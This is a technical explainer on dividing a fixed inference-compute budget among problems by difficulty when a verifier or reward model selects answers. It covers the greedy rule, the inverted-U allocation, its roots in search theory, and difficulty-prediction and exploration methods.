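# Allocating inference compute by problem difficulty when a verifier selects the answers, and how far this works for reward models

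## What is being allocated: samples, checks and a shared budget

A large language model's answers are partly random, so the same model can fail a problem on one run and solve it on the next. Developers therefore often run it many times and submit one of the results. This technique, called repeated sampling, spends computing power at inference time (when the model is in use) instead of on training a better model. Developers choose which result to submit using a verifier, which can be anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer, such as a suite of unit tests or a second language model instructed to look for mistakes. The model that writes the candidates is the policy, though many papers call it the generator.

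For a single problem, the only decision is when to stop. Usually, though, hundreds of problems share one budget, so each attempt at one problem leaves fewer for the others. Bae (2026) notes in *Give Up to Get More* that training and testing reasoning models both involve dividing repeated attempts among a fixed set of problems.

### A batch of 89 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, which an AI agent carries out by running commands on a computer. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, describe one task from the series, in which the agent is given a slow database query and must write a faster one that returns the same results. They also published five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks, 445 in total, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* to compare verifiers. The benchmark's own grader determines whether each run is correct. All five runs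 pass on 50 tasks, none pass on 3, and only some pass on the other 36.

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct. Here it was 86 of 89. Verified success is the share for which the submitted answer is correct, so it also depends on the verifier. Kwok and colleagues' method, which scores the record of each run, got 74 tasks right when Sun and colleagues ran it with gpt-5.6-luna, and about 78 in its best published configuration, which used a different model. Sun and colleagues' own verifier also inspects the files the agent left behind and runs checks on them. It got 80 right, though this figure is slightly generous because they gave credit whenever a passing run was among those tied for first place. Depending on the verifier, the system submitted a wrong result on between 6 and 12 tasks for which the agent had produced a correct one.

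Every task got five runs, which is uniform allocation. On the 50 tasks where all five runs passed, one run each would have been enough. The other 200 runs turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody knew beforehand which tasks those would be.

### Kinds of verifier

Programmatic verifiers, which run a fixed check, are the most dependable. Unit tests run code and compare its output with the expected output, a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, and an answer key shows whether the answer to a sum is correct. Even these verifiers can be wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, had test suites that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code. Two rates describe the errors of any verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The false acceptance rate is the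 probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and the true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a correct one.

Where no such program exists, developers can train a reward model, a model that reads a candidate and outputs a score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues did this for grade-school math in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time they used best-of-N with N = 100, drawing 100 new solutions per problem and submitting the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

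Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is an outcome reward model, since its training labels depend only on the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct. A process reward model learns from labels on the individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human step labels and scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. The product is the model's estimate of the probability that every step is right. It falls quickly as solutions get longer. Ten steps at 95% each give a solution score of about 60%.

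Both of these reward models score a solution in one pass, and a second pass gives the same score, so running them longer doesn't improve their judgement. Running longer can improve the judgement of a generative verifier, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a candidate before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error this reasoning can catch. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but come with 20% off as a bundle. The candidate solution applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, so it prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. An ordinary reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the bundle price as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

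Zhang and colleagues computed that second score by sampling 32 written checks of a solution and averaging the probability of the word "Yes" at the end of each. A judge call is one such check, run on one candidate or one pair of candidates. The simplest verifier of this kind is an LLM judge, an off-the-shelf model prompted to assess the answer, with no special training. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, use the same division between models that output a score, which they call discriminative, and models that write a critique.

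### Pass rates, and how coverage pulls away from verified success

The pass rate, written p, is the probability that one attempt by a given policy solves a given problem. It belongs to the pair, so a problem can be hard for one model and trivial for another. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.27, ten attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Applying the same formula to a benchmark's average pass rate can greatly overestimate how many problems get a correct answer, because the average hides differences between problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 128 competition problems from MATH. The model's average pass rate is 27%, but ten attempts per problem produce a correct answer for only 61% of the problems, because it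 almost never solves 44 of them. This variation is also the reason to allocate attempts by difficulty. If every problem had the same pass rate, there would be no basis for giving some more attempts than others before the first attempt.

Iyengar's data come from Brown and colleagues, who in 2024 drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on math, programming and formal-proof benchmarks. To estimate coverage at k attempts from a larger stock of N samples, of which C are correct, they computed for each problem

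1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

which is the chance that a random handful of k contains at least one correct sample, and averaged over problems. Coverage kept rising over the whole range for almost every model. On SWE-bench Lite, where attempts are expensive and they stopped at 250, it went from 15.9% to 56%. A very small model, Gemma-2B, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of programming-contest problems. The exception was Pythia, an older family of models with less code in its training data, which solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 tries.

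With a programmatic verifier, that growth in coverage turns more or less directly into solved problems. On the two sets of math word problems, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer without the answer key. These were majority voting (submitting the most common final answer), best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. In Iyengar's reanalysis of the same release, majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%.

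Iyengar writes verified success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the verifier selects a correct one given that it exists. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a critical review from 2026, also argues for measuring these factors separately from the final result. In Brown and colleagues' results at 100 samples, dividing the final success rate (40.50%) by the rate at which a correct candidate exists (82.9%) gives a selection rate of 49%. At 10,000 samples, the selection rate is 42%. Measuring the factors separately is useful here because it shows that selection got worse even as more pools contained a correct answer.

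For majority voting, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the reason in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on whatever answer the policy gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make the wrong result more certain. On 500 MATH problems with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they found that voting stopped improving at about 64 samples and 45% accuracy, while coverage reached 88% by 256 samples. A reward model can select a less common answer, but its success depends on how well it ranks a rare correct answer against many wrong ones.

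Most of the correct answers in these pools came from valid reasoning, which affects whether a better verifier could find them. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the correct final answer on grade-school problems. More than 90% had valid reasoning, including on problems the model rarely solved.

Those results come from models that are weak by present standards. The gap is smaller for recent agents but has not closed. Kwok and colleagues report that a perfect verifier choosing among all runs on the public Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard would reach 98.9%, while they achieved 86.5%. The 98.9% figure pools runs from many different agents, so it is a loose upper bound. Sun and colleagues' comparison of 86 out of 89 with 80 out of 89 is cleaner because both figures come from the same 445 runs.

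### Two places to spend, and three choices

Compute can go to the policy, as more attempts, or to the verifier, as more work on each candidate. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) counts both in a single formula. Making S attempts with V judge calls on each uses compute proportional to S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a check relative to the length of a solution. The paper's trained verifier wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. A budget of 65 units then allows 65 attempts with no checks, 13 attempts with 2 checks each, or 5 attempts with 6 checks each. With too few checks, the system may miss a correct candidate, but adding checks leaves room for fewer attempts and makes it more likely that no candidate is correct.

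Some systems use many samples and many checks. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, starts its most compute-intensive search with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 written checks of each proof, for a total of 4,096 judge calls before any revision (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It then refines the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 of its checks. This stopping rule is already a form of allocation by difficulty, because the search can end after a round or two on an easy problem but run for all 16 on a hard one.

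Work on adaptive compute covers several decisions, and a result about one may not hold for another. The most basic decision is how many attempts to give each problem. An attempt is one complete run of a fixed procedure. In Bae's definition, that procedure can include self-correction or a tree search, as long as repeated runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

The choice of search method is separate from the size of the budget. The standard example is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which sorts questions into five difficulty levels by the policy's own pass rate, estimated from 2,048 samples per question, and picks the best-performing strategy for each level. Under that scheme, two problems can receive the same budget and differ only in how the system spends it, so good results from it are not evidence that hard problems should get more attempts.

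A developer can also vary the number of judge calls, for example by making five attempts at every task but checking the candidates once on some tasks and sixteen times on others. The length of a single chain of reasoning is a separate choice, and *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a longer chain doesn't guarantee a better answer. Separating these choices leaves considerably less evidence about each one. Of the 221 papers Bae collected that divide inference compute unevenly among inputs, only 98 allocate repeated attempts, by a rough first count.

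The 89 Terminal-Bench tasks show how differently attempts and checks can behave on the same batch:

| Outcome of the five runs | Tasks | Runs used | Can more attempts raise coverage? | Can more checking change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 50 | 250 | No | No |
| Some pass | 36 | 180 | No, a correct run exists | Yes |
| None pass | 3 | 15 | Possibly | No |

More attempts can add coverage only on the 3 tasks that the agent failed every time, and even there they may be wasted if its pass rate is close to zero. More checking can't help on those 3 and can matter only on the 36 tasks with mixed results. A developer who assumes that hard problems need more of everything would give the same problems both more attempts and more checking. Bae's experiments tested whether hard problems should get more attempts, but they used programmatic verifiers and did not cover learned ones. The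 remaining questions are which problems should get more than an equal share of the budget, and whether the answer changes when the compute goes to the verifier.

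## Where one more attempt is worth most

Giving the hardest problems the most attempts is often a mistake, even for a developer who knows much more than real developers do. Suppose the developer knows the pass rate of every problem in a batch and has a verifier that never makes a mistake. Attempts are independent, each uses the same amount of compute, and the developer must decide how many to give each problem before making any.

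### The value of the next attempt

After k attempts, a problem with pass rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of being solved. One more attempt raises this to 1 − (1 − p)^(k+1). The difference is the marginal value of attempt k + 1:

p(1 − p)^k.

Attempt k + 1 adds a solve only if the first k attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k, and this one succeeds, which has probability p. On an easy problem, an earlier attempt has almost certainly succeeded, and on a very hard one, the new attempt will almost certainly fail. A tenth attempt adds about 0.001 expected solves at either p = 0.5 or p = 0.001, but 0.039 at p = 0.1, nearly forty times as much.

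Bae finds the peak for any k by differentiating with respect to p, which gives (1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − (k + 1)p). The derivative is positive below p = 1/(k + 1) and negative above it, so a second attempt is worth most at a pass rate of 0.5, a fifth at 0.2 and a twentieth at 0.05.

### Why a greedy rule is optimal

A greedy rule assigns attempts one at a time, each to the problem where another attempt would currently add the most value. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Damani and colleagues (2025) with using this rule for language models.

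The greedy rule is optimal here because a good early choice can't spoil later ones, as often happens when greedy rules fail. Each problem has a list of marginal values, one per attempt, starting with the first. The values in each list only go down, and attempts on one problem don't change another problem's list. A plan with a budget of S attempts collects S values, taking each list in order from the top. No plan can do better than the S largest values across all the lists, and because each list is in descending order, the greedy rule collects exactly those.

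Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, traces this result to work on resource allocation from 1966 and 1986, and also states it in terms of a threshold, λ. An allocation is optimal if, for some λ, every attempt in the plan is worth at least λ and the next attempt on any problem would be worth at most λ.

### Five problems and 20 attempts

The example has five problems, with pass rates p from 0.9 down to 0.002, and a budget of 20 attempts. In the last column, attempts are proportional to 1 − p, rounded so that every problem gets at least one. This simple difficulty-proportional rule gives harder problems more attempts, with no exception for hopeless ones.

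| Pass rate | Greedy | Uniform | Proportional to 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| **Expected solves** | **3.02** | **2.72** | **2.69** |

Compared with uniform allocation, the greedy rule takes two attempts from the easiest problem and all four from the hardest, which loses only 0.018 expected solves. It gives four of these attempts to the problem with a 0.2 chance of success per attempt and two to the problem with a 0.05 chance, which adds 0.321 expected solves.

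The difficulty-proportional rule does slightly worse than giving every problem the same number of attempts. It gives the hardest problem two extra attempts, which add only 0.004 expected solves. It leaves the easiest problem with a single attempt, which has a one-in-ten chance of failing, even though a second attempt would nearly always succeed.

The last attempt the greedy rule allocates is the sixth on the problem with a 0.05 chance of success per attempt, worth 0.0387. The best attempt it leaves out is the seventh on the same problem, worth 0.0368, so the threshold λ lies between these two values. A first attempt on the hardest problem is worth 0.002, about a twentieth of λ.

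### The inverted U

If attempts could be divided into fractions, there would be a formula for the whole allocation. Bae derives it by replacing the pass rate with r = −ln(1 − p), so that the chance of k failures in a row becomes e^(−rk). For small pass rates r is almost the same as p. At the optimum, the marginal value r·e^(−rk) must equal the same λ on every problem that gets any attempts. Solving for k gives

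k* = max(0, ln(r/λ) / r).

The right λ makes the allocations add up to the budget. Lowering λ makes more attempts worthwhile, which raises the total. For the five problems and a budget of 20 attempts, λ is 0.0376, and the formula gives 1.8, 4.2, 8.0, 6.0 and 0 attempts. This is close to the greedy allocation, which uses whole numbers.

Plotted against pass rate, k* has the shape of an inverted U:

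- Where r is below λ, a problem gets nothing. In the example the cut-off is a pass rate of about 3.7%.
- Between r = λ and r = eλ (with e ≈ 2.72), easier problems get more attempts than harder ones.
- The peak is at r = eλ. In the example this is a pass rate of just under 10%, and a problem there would get almost 10 attempts.
- Above the peak, harder problems get more attempts than easier ones.

A rule that allocates attempts in proportion to difficulty therefore moves them in the right direction only among problems whose success rate is above the peak. Below the peak, it takes attempts from problems that might be solved and gives them to problems that almost certainly won't be.

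By the same formula, the chance of solving a problem above the cut-off is 1 − λ/r, which is about 63% at the peak, where problems get the most attempts. The best allocation leaves harder problems with a lower chance of being solved, because the extra attempts needed to bring them level with easy ones would solve more problems elsewhere.

A larger budget lowers λ, which moves both the cut-off and the peak toward harder problems. The greedy allocations for the same five problems show how far they can move:

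| Total attempts | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.002 | Expected solves, greedy | Expected solves, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| 95 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 63 | 0 | 3.95 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 11 | 29 | 97 | 859 | 4.81 | 4.33 |

The hardest problem gets no attempts until the budget reaches 96. With a budget of 1,000 attempts, it gets 859, and each problem gets more attempts than any easier one. Whether a problem is hopeless therefore depends on both the problem and the budget. Bae notes that a set of problems counts as hard in this sense when the number of attempts per problem multiplied by the pass rate is small, so giving harder problems more attempts can still be best on a benchmark with modest accuracy if the budget is large.

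Even when that direction is right, the amounts can be badly wrong. The headroom is the gap between uniform allocation and the best allocation possible with known pass rates. With 95 attempts, allocating in proportion to 1 − p captures about half of the headroom on these five problems. With 1,000 attempts, it captures about a quarter, because the two hardest problems have 1 − p values of 0.95 and 0.998 and so get nearly equal shares, when the harder one should get almost nine times as many attempts as the other.

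Many systems require at least one attempt per problem, since a blank answer is sure to be wrong. With 20 attempts, this requirement moves one attempt from the problem at 0.05 to the problem at 0.002, which lowers expected solves only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.99. Very easy and very hard problems then both get one attempt, and the problems in between share the rest.

The assumption of a perfect verifier matters more. Nguyen also uses the formula for majority voting, which needs no verifier, but warns that the formula fits less well as attempts accumulate. It then favours problems with low pass rates, where a correct answer will rarely win the vote.

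### When the goal is a high score

In many tasks, such as writing an essay or planning a short delivery route, candidates get a score instead of being right or wrong, so a pass rate has no meaning. The developer wants the highest score, so the value of one more sample depends on how much it is likely to raise the best score so far.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, studied this for reward models. They took two partial solutions to a competition math problem, had a small Llama model complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal distribution. If that holds, the expected best of N scores is

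μ + σE(N),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal curve fitted to the tail, and E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. One more sample adds σ(E(N + 1) − E(N)). The mean μ has dropped out, so a prompt on which every answer scores badly deserves as many samples as one on which every answer scores well, provided the two tails are equally wide.

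Suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and share a budget of eight samples. The greedy rule gives two samples to the first prompt and six to the second. Compared with four each, this raises the sum of their expected best scores by about 0.25, whatever their means are.

A prompt's scores may have a large standard deviation only because some of its answers are terrible, and more samples don't help there. Li and colleagues therefore estimate σ from the top scores alone. They then choose the number of samples for each prompt by maximising a weighted sum of expected best scores, which is again a concave problem and easy to solve.

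In 1934 Jerzy Neyman studied a similar problem, how a survey should divide its interviews among groups of a population. With n interviews, the sampling variance of a group's average is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation within the group, so one more interview reduces the variance by roughly σ²/n². Setting this reduction equal across groups of the same size makes n proportional to σ. Groups whose members differ more therefore get more interviews, and a group whose members are all alike needs very few, even if its average is unusual. For two groups with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and eight interviews in total, Neyman's rule also gives two and six. The two variances then sum to 2.0, which is 20% less than the 2.5 from an equal split.

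Bae treats Neyman's rule as one case of a more general result. Suppose the expected loss on problem i after k attempts is

a + b·k^(−α),

where a is the part that no amount of sampling removes, b is the size of the part that sampling can reduce, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. Each problem has its own a and b, but all share the same α. The best allocation makes k proportional to b^(1/(1+α)). Compared with uniform allocation, it reduces the removable loss by a share of

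1 − M_q(b) / M_1(b), with q = 1/(1 + α).

M_1 is the ordinary average of the b values. M_q is a power mean, found by raising each value to the power q, averaging, and raising the result to the power 1/q. Neyman's rule is the case α = 1, where b is the variance. In the survey example, the b values are 1 and 9, so M_1 is 5 and M_q is 4, which gives the same 20%.

This expression is the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unequally the removable loss is distributed among the problems. If every b is the same, the index is zero and reallocation gains nothing. Making every problem ten times harder multiplies both means by ten, so the gain doesn't change. The gain doesn't depend on the size of the budget either.

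The allocation also has no inverted U under this model. Any problem with some removable loss gets some attempts, and problems with more removable loss get more attempts, though less than in proportion. With α = 1, a problem with nine times the removable loss gets three times the attempts. Giving harder problems more attempts is reasonable for a score of this kind, if "harder" means that more sampling would still bring large improvements.

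Bae checked the formula against stored samples. On 492 MATH problems with about 1,830 samples each, the best allocation cut the total loss by 19% with scores from an outcome reward model and by 15% with scores from a process reward model. On grade-school problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, it cut the loss by only about 1%. These figures assume that the developer already knows how each problem's best score grows with sampling. The formula's estimates had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with the true gain on the grade-school problems, but 0.77 and 0.78 on MATH, where α varied from problem to problem.

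The spread of difficulty was positively correlated with the gain in all nine of Bae's tests with continuous scores, while the correlation with average difficulty was positive in some tests and negative in others. That supports the theory, but with the outcome reward model on MATH, average difficulty was a stronger predictor than spread, with a correlation of −0.82 compared with +0.50. The formula can't explain this because it assumes that the removable loss shrinks at the same rate on every problem.

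A study of route planning gives clearer evidence. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, tested three neural networks that propose many tours through a set of cities and keep the shortest. On the kind of map the networks had trained on, reallocating samples closed at most 2.5% of the remaining gap to a reference tour. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar maps, it closed 12% to 13% for the two networks that struggled with the unfamiliar ones, and 0.5% for the one that didn't. But improving each tour with a simple local search, which took about 3 milliseconds, shrank the gap roughly ten times more than reallocation did and left almost nothing for reallocation to gain.

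### Where the rule comes from

The mathematics of the inverted U goes back to the hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician working for the US Navy, studied how to divide a limited amount of searching among areas of sea where a submarine might be. He set out the theory in a 1946 report and revised it in Koopman (1957). *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) works through the derivation. If an aircraft detects targets within a strip of width W and flies a random path of length L over an area A containing the submarine, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−WL/A). The chance of solving a problem in k attempts has the same form, with r in place of W/A. The best way to divide the searching also has the same form as the best way to divide attempts. Areas below a threshold get no searching, and the others get an amount that depends on a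 logarithm.

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) describes a version with separate looks instead of continuous flying. If each look into the right area finds the target with probability α, the k-th look is the first to find it with probability α(1 − α)^(k−1). The marginal value of the k-th attempt at a problem has the same formula, with the pass rate in place of α. Search theory also includes the probability that the target is in each area to begin with. If the areas differ only in that probability, the likelier ones always get more searching. The inverted U appears when they differ in how quickly a search would succeed, as problems with different pass rates do.

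Richardson also gives a practical way to find the allocation. The searcher picks a value of λ, chooses the effort for each area separately to maximise the chance of detection minus λ times the resources used, and adjusts λ until the total resources used match the budget. The same method works for language models when attempts on some problems use more compute than attempts on others.

Lawrence Stone extended the theory in his 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. Richardson credits him with showing that, if extra effort always brings diminishing returns, a plan that makes the best use of each successive bit of effort also makes the best use of the total. This is why you can follow the greedy rule without knowing the budget in advance. In the example above, the first five attempts are the same whether the budget is 5 or 1,000.

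The comparison fails in one respect. Engler notes Koopman's finding that, in the two-area search, replanning after an unsuccessful search gains nothing. There is only one submarine, so all the searchers can learn while the search continues is that they haven't found it yet, and the original plan already allowed for that. With a batch of problems, replanning can help because solving one problem frees its remaining attempts for the others.

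Crowdsourcing researchers reached a similar rule for paying people to label data. In *Optimistic Knowledge Gradient Policy for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2013) studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget when some items are more ambiguous than others. Computing the best policy exactly takes too long, so they proposed an approximation. Bae quotes their advice to put "highly ambiguous instances aside to save budget". The hopeless items here are those on which labellers split evenly, since another label would do little to settle them.

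Problems of middling difficulty are also useful in reinforcement learning, but for a different reason. Under the standard methods, a model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt or on none. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore favour training problems with a predicted pass rate p near 0.5, where the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is largest. The value of a second attempt is also p(1 − p). Once the model is trained, they sort new problems into three groups by predicted difficulty and give fewer attempts both to the easy ones and to those that look unsolvable.

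Much of the work on language models has not adopted the rule. At least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed give the most attempts to the hardest problems, including hopeless ones. Most of these report gains over uniform allocation, and their rules were probably close to optimal where budgets were large relative to the difficulty of the problems.

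## Predicting difficulty and fixing the allocation in advance

The greedy rule needs the pass rate of every problem, which developers rarely know. They have to estimate it, or estimate directly how much more sampling would help, and then divide the budget. The simplest approach is to fix the number of attempts for each problem before the main round of sampling. All the attempts can then run in parallel, which is faster than waiting for each result before choosing the next problem. But estimating difficulty also uses compute, and some of the largest savings in the literature are calculated without including it.

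### Choosing a search method for each difficulty level

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, every question gets the same compute budget, and difficulty determines only how the system uses it. The policy was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023, and the test set was 500 questions from MATH.

One experiment compared best-of-N with beam search. In beam search, the policy writes several first steps, a process reward model scores them, and the system keeps only the best ones. The policy then writes several continuations of each of these, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Beam search beat best-of-N on the third and fourth of the five difficulty levels. On the two easiest levels it got worse as the budget grew, probably because it was exploiting errors in the reward model. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive steps that added nothing. No method made much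 progress on the hardest level.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a version of the policy they had trained to revise its own answers. Spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best for easy questions, while a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked best for hard ones.

To choose a method for each difficulty level, the researchers split the level's questions in half, found the method that worked best on one half and measured it on the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Testing on separate questions keeps a method from looking good only because it suited the questions used to choose it. With 16 samples per question, choosing the search method this way came close to best-of-N with 64. When the researchers chose the mix of revisions and fresh attempts this way, 64 samples beat best-of-N with 256.

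Both results are roughly fourfold savings, but neither includes the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty. The savings are 48 and 192 samples per question, whereas the difficulty estimates used 2,048, more than ten times the larger saving. Calculating the true pass rate also requires an answer key. A second version avoids this by using the verifier's average score instead, but it still needs the 2,048 samples. It worked about as well, except that search lost some of its advantage at larger budgets.

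The paper acknowledges this omission and suggests that the same samples could be used both to estimate difficulty and to search for an answer. But a system that already has 2,048 scored solutions to a question could just submit one of them. The fourfold saving is better understood as an estimate of how much compute would be saved if estimating difficulty took none.

The paper compared a small model that drew extra samples with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once. When the two used the same total compute, counting both training and use, the small model usually did better on easy questions and the larger model usually did better on the hardest.

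### Predicting pass rates from the prompt

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, predicted how hard a new problem would be for a language model without any trial attempts at it. When a model reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, before it writes anything. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers how often the model would succeed. In some experiments they instead fine-tuned a copy of the model to make the prediction. Both methods use very little compute compared with writing an answer.

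Where answers are right or wrong, the predicted pass rate gives the marginal value of every attempt through the formula p(1 − p)^k. For chat, where a reward model scores the answers, the probe predicts the gain from each additional sample directly. The system can then use the predictions in two ways:

- In the batch version, the greedy rule divides the budget among all the prompts in a batch.
- In the binned version, the developer sorts a separate set of prompts into bins by predicted difficulty and works out the best number of samples for each bin. Each new prompt then gets the number for its bin, so the system doesn't need to wait for a full batch.

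On 3,000 math problems, with the 7-billion-parameter model Mathstral, both versions matched uniform allocation with 25% to 50% fewer samples when the budget averaged at least eight samples per problem. At smaller budgets they gained little.

The baseline makes these savings look larger than they would be in many real systems. Damani and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, which assumes an answer key or an equally good verifier. A system with such a verifier could check each answer as it arrived and stop at the first correct one. The uniform baseline kept sampling easy problems after solving them, so stopping early would provide part of the saving without predicting difficulty.

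#### Small errors on unsolvable problems

The results on code were mixed. The policy, a version of StarCoder-15B, had an estimated pass rate of zero on half of the contest problems and on 5% of the problems in the math experiment. Both versions beat uniform allocation when the budget averaged fewer than eight samples per problem. At larger budgets, the binned version still did better than uniform allocation, but the batch version did worse.

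Damani and colleagues attribute this to small prediction errors on unsolvable problems. Suppose the probe predicts a 1% pass rate for a problem whose true pass rate is zero. The formula then gives the first attempt a value of 0.01 and the ninetieth a value of 0.004, which is still slightly more than the value of an eighth attempt at a problem with a 50% pass rate. The greedy rule would therefore make at least 90 futile attempts at the first problem before making an eighth at the second.

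This also explains why the trouble appears only at larger budgets. At small budgets, the threshold λ is well above 0.01, so the rule ignores a problem with a predicted pass rate of 1%. As the budget grows, λ falls below 0.01 and the rule starts giving these problems attempts. The binned version limits this by giving every problem in its lowest bin the same number of attempts, based on how often problems in that bin are actually solvable.

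The code probe was about as accurate as the math probe. Measured by prediction loss, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between predicting the average for every problem and predicting as well as possible, while the math probe closed 60%. For allocation, confusing a success rate of 0% with one of 1% can matter more than confusing 50% with 60%, so a difficulty predictor can score well on average and still lead to a poor allocation.

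#### Ordinary chat and extreme chat

Damani and colleagues tested their method on chat with real user prompts, a small Gemma model and at most eight samples per prompt. On the full test set, it needed 0% to 10% fewer samples than uniform allocation to reach the same average reward. Perfect predictions would have saved only 15% to 25%, so a better probe could not have changed the result much.

They then tested it on only the 10% of these prompts whose rewards varied least from sample to sample and the 10% whose rewards varied most. The saving rose to between 25% and 40%. This fits the theory for continuous scores, since extra samples barely help on the first group and help a great deal on the second.

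The researchers meant the subset to represent a more varied population of users than their dataset does, though they did not try to find out how varied real users are. The larger figure therefore applies only to a developer whose prompts have a similarly extreme mix. For the chat prompts they collected, uniform allocation was almost as good.

#### The cost of training the probe

Predicting difficulty takes little compute, but generating the predictor's training data takes much more. For math, Damani and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of about 15,000 training problems, or 1.9 million responses. They sampled another million for code and 400,000 for chat. The reported budgets exclude all of these samples. A developer who cuts attempts from 16 to 8 per problem would have to process about 240,000 math problems to save as many responses as the math training data required.

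That could be worthwhile for a service with many users, especially because one probe can cover problems from several sources. A probe trained on other math problems did about as well on MATH as one trained on MATH itself. But for code, the official test set had a very different mix of difficulties from the training problems, so the researchers took their test problems from the same collection as the training problems instead. They left adapting to such changes for future work.

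### Using part of the budget to explore

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) allocates the budget without training a predictor. It samples every prompt a fixed number of times, uses the scores to estimate what further samples would add, and then divides the rest of the budget based on those estimates. The first samples count toward the budget and can still be selected as the answer.

They illustrate the idea with two problems that have pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and share 50 attempts. Giving each problem 25 attempts solves 1.72 problems on average. A better plan starts with ten attempts at each, which almost always solves the easy problem and leaves 30 attempts for the hard one if it is still unsolved. This raises the average to 1.87.

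The experiments used scores from reward models instead of right and wrong answers. In the main setting, five prompts share 600 samples, an average of 120 each. The method works in three steps:

1. It draws 90 samples for each prompt and scores them with the reward model.
2. It fits a smooth curve to each prompt's scores and simulates how far the best score would rise with more samples.
3. It assigns the remaining 150 samples with the greedy rule.

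Raman and colleagues call the first step a small exploration budget, but it uses 75% of the samples. The method can reallocate only the remaining quarter between prompts, which limits its possible gain. The comparison with uniform allocation is still fair because both use 600 samples in total. The policy runs in two rounds, and the calculation between them took less than 0.14 seconds in their timing test.

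They tested all 12 combinations of four language models and three reward models, running each on 50 batches of prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, 100 times per batch. Their main measure, the win rate, is the probability that the sum of the five best scores is higher than under uniform allocation, with ties counting as half. An allocation no better than uniform would get 0.50. The median batch got between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the combination. Larger batches, which offer more opportunities to move samples, did better. For one combination, increasing the batch from 3 to 20 prompts raised the average win rate by about 0.15.

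#### Competing with larger budgets

Raman and colleagues also report that the method competes with uniform budgets about 20% larger. This second measure is the average of the largest uniform budget that the method can still match or beat. On AlpacaEval, the medians were between 148 and 153 samples per prompt, while the method used 120.

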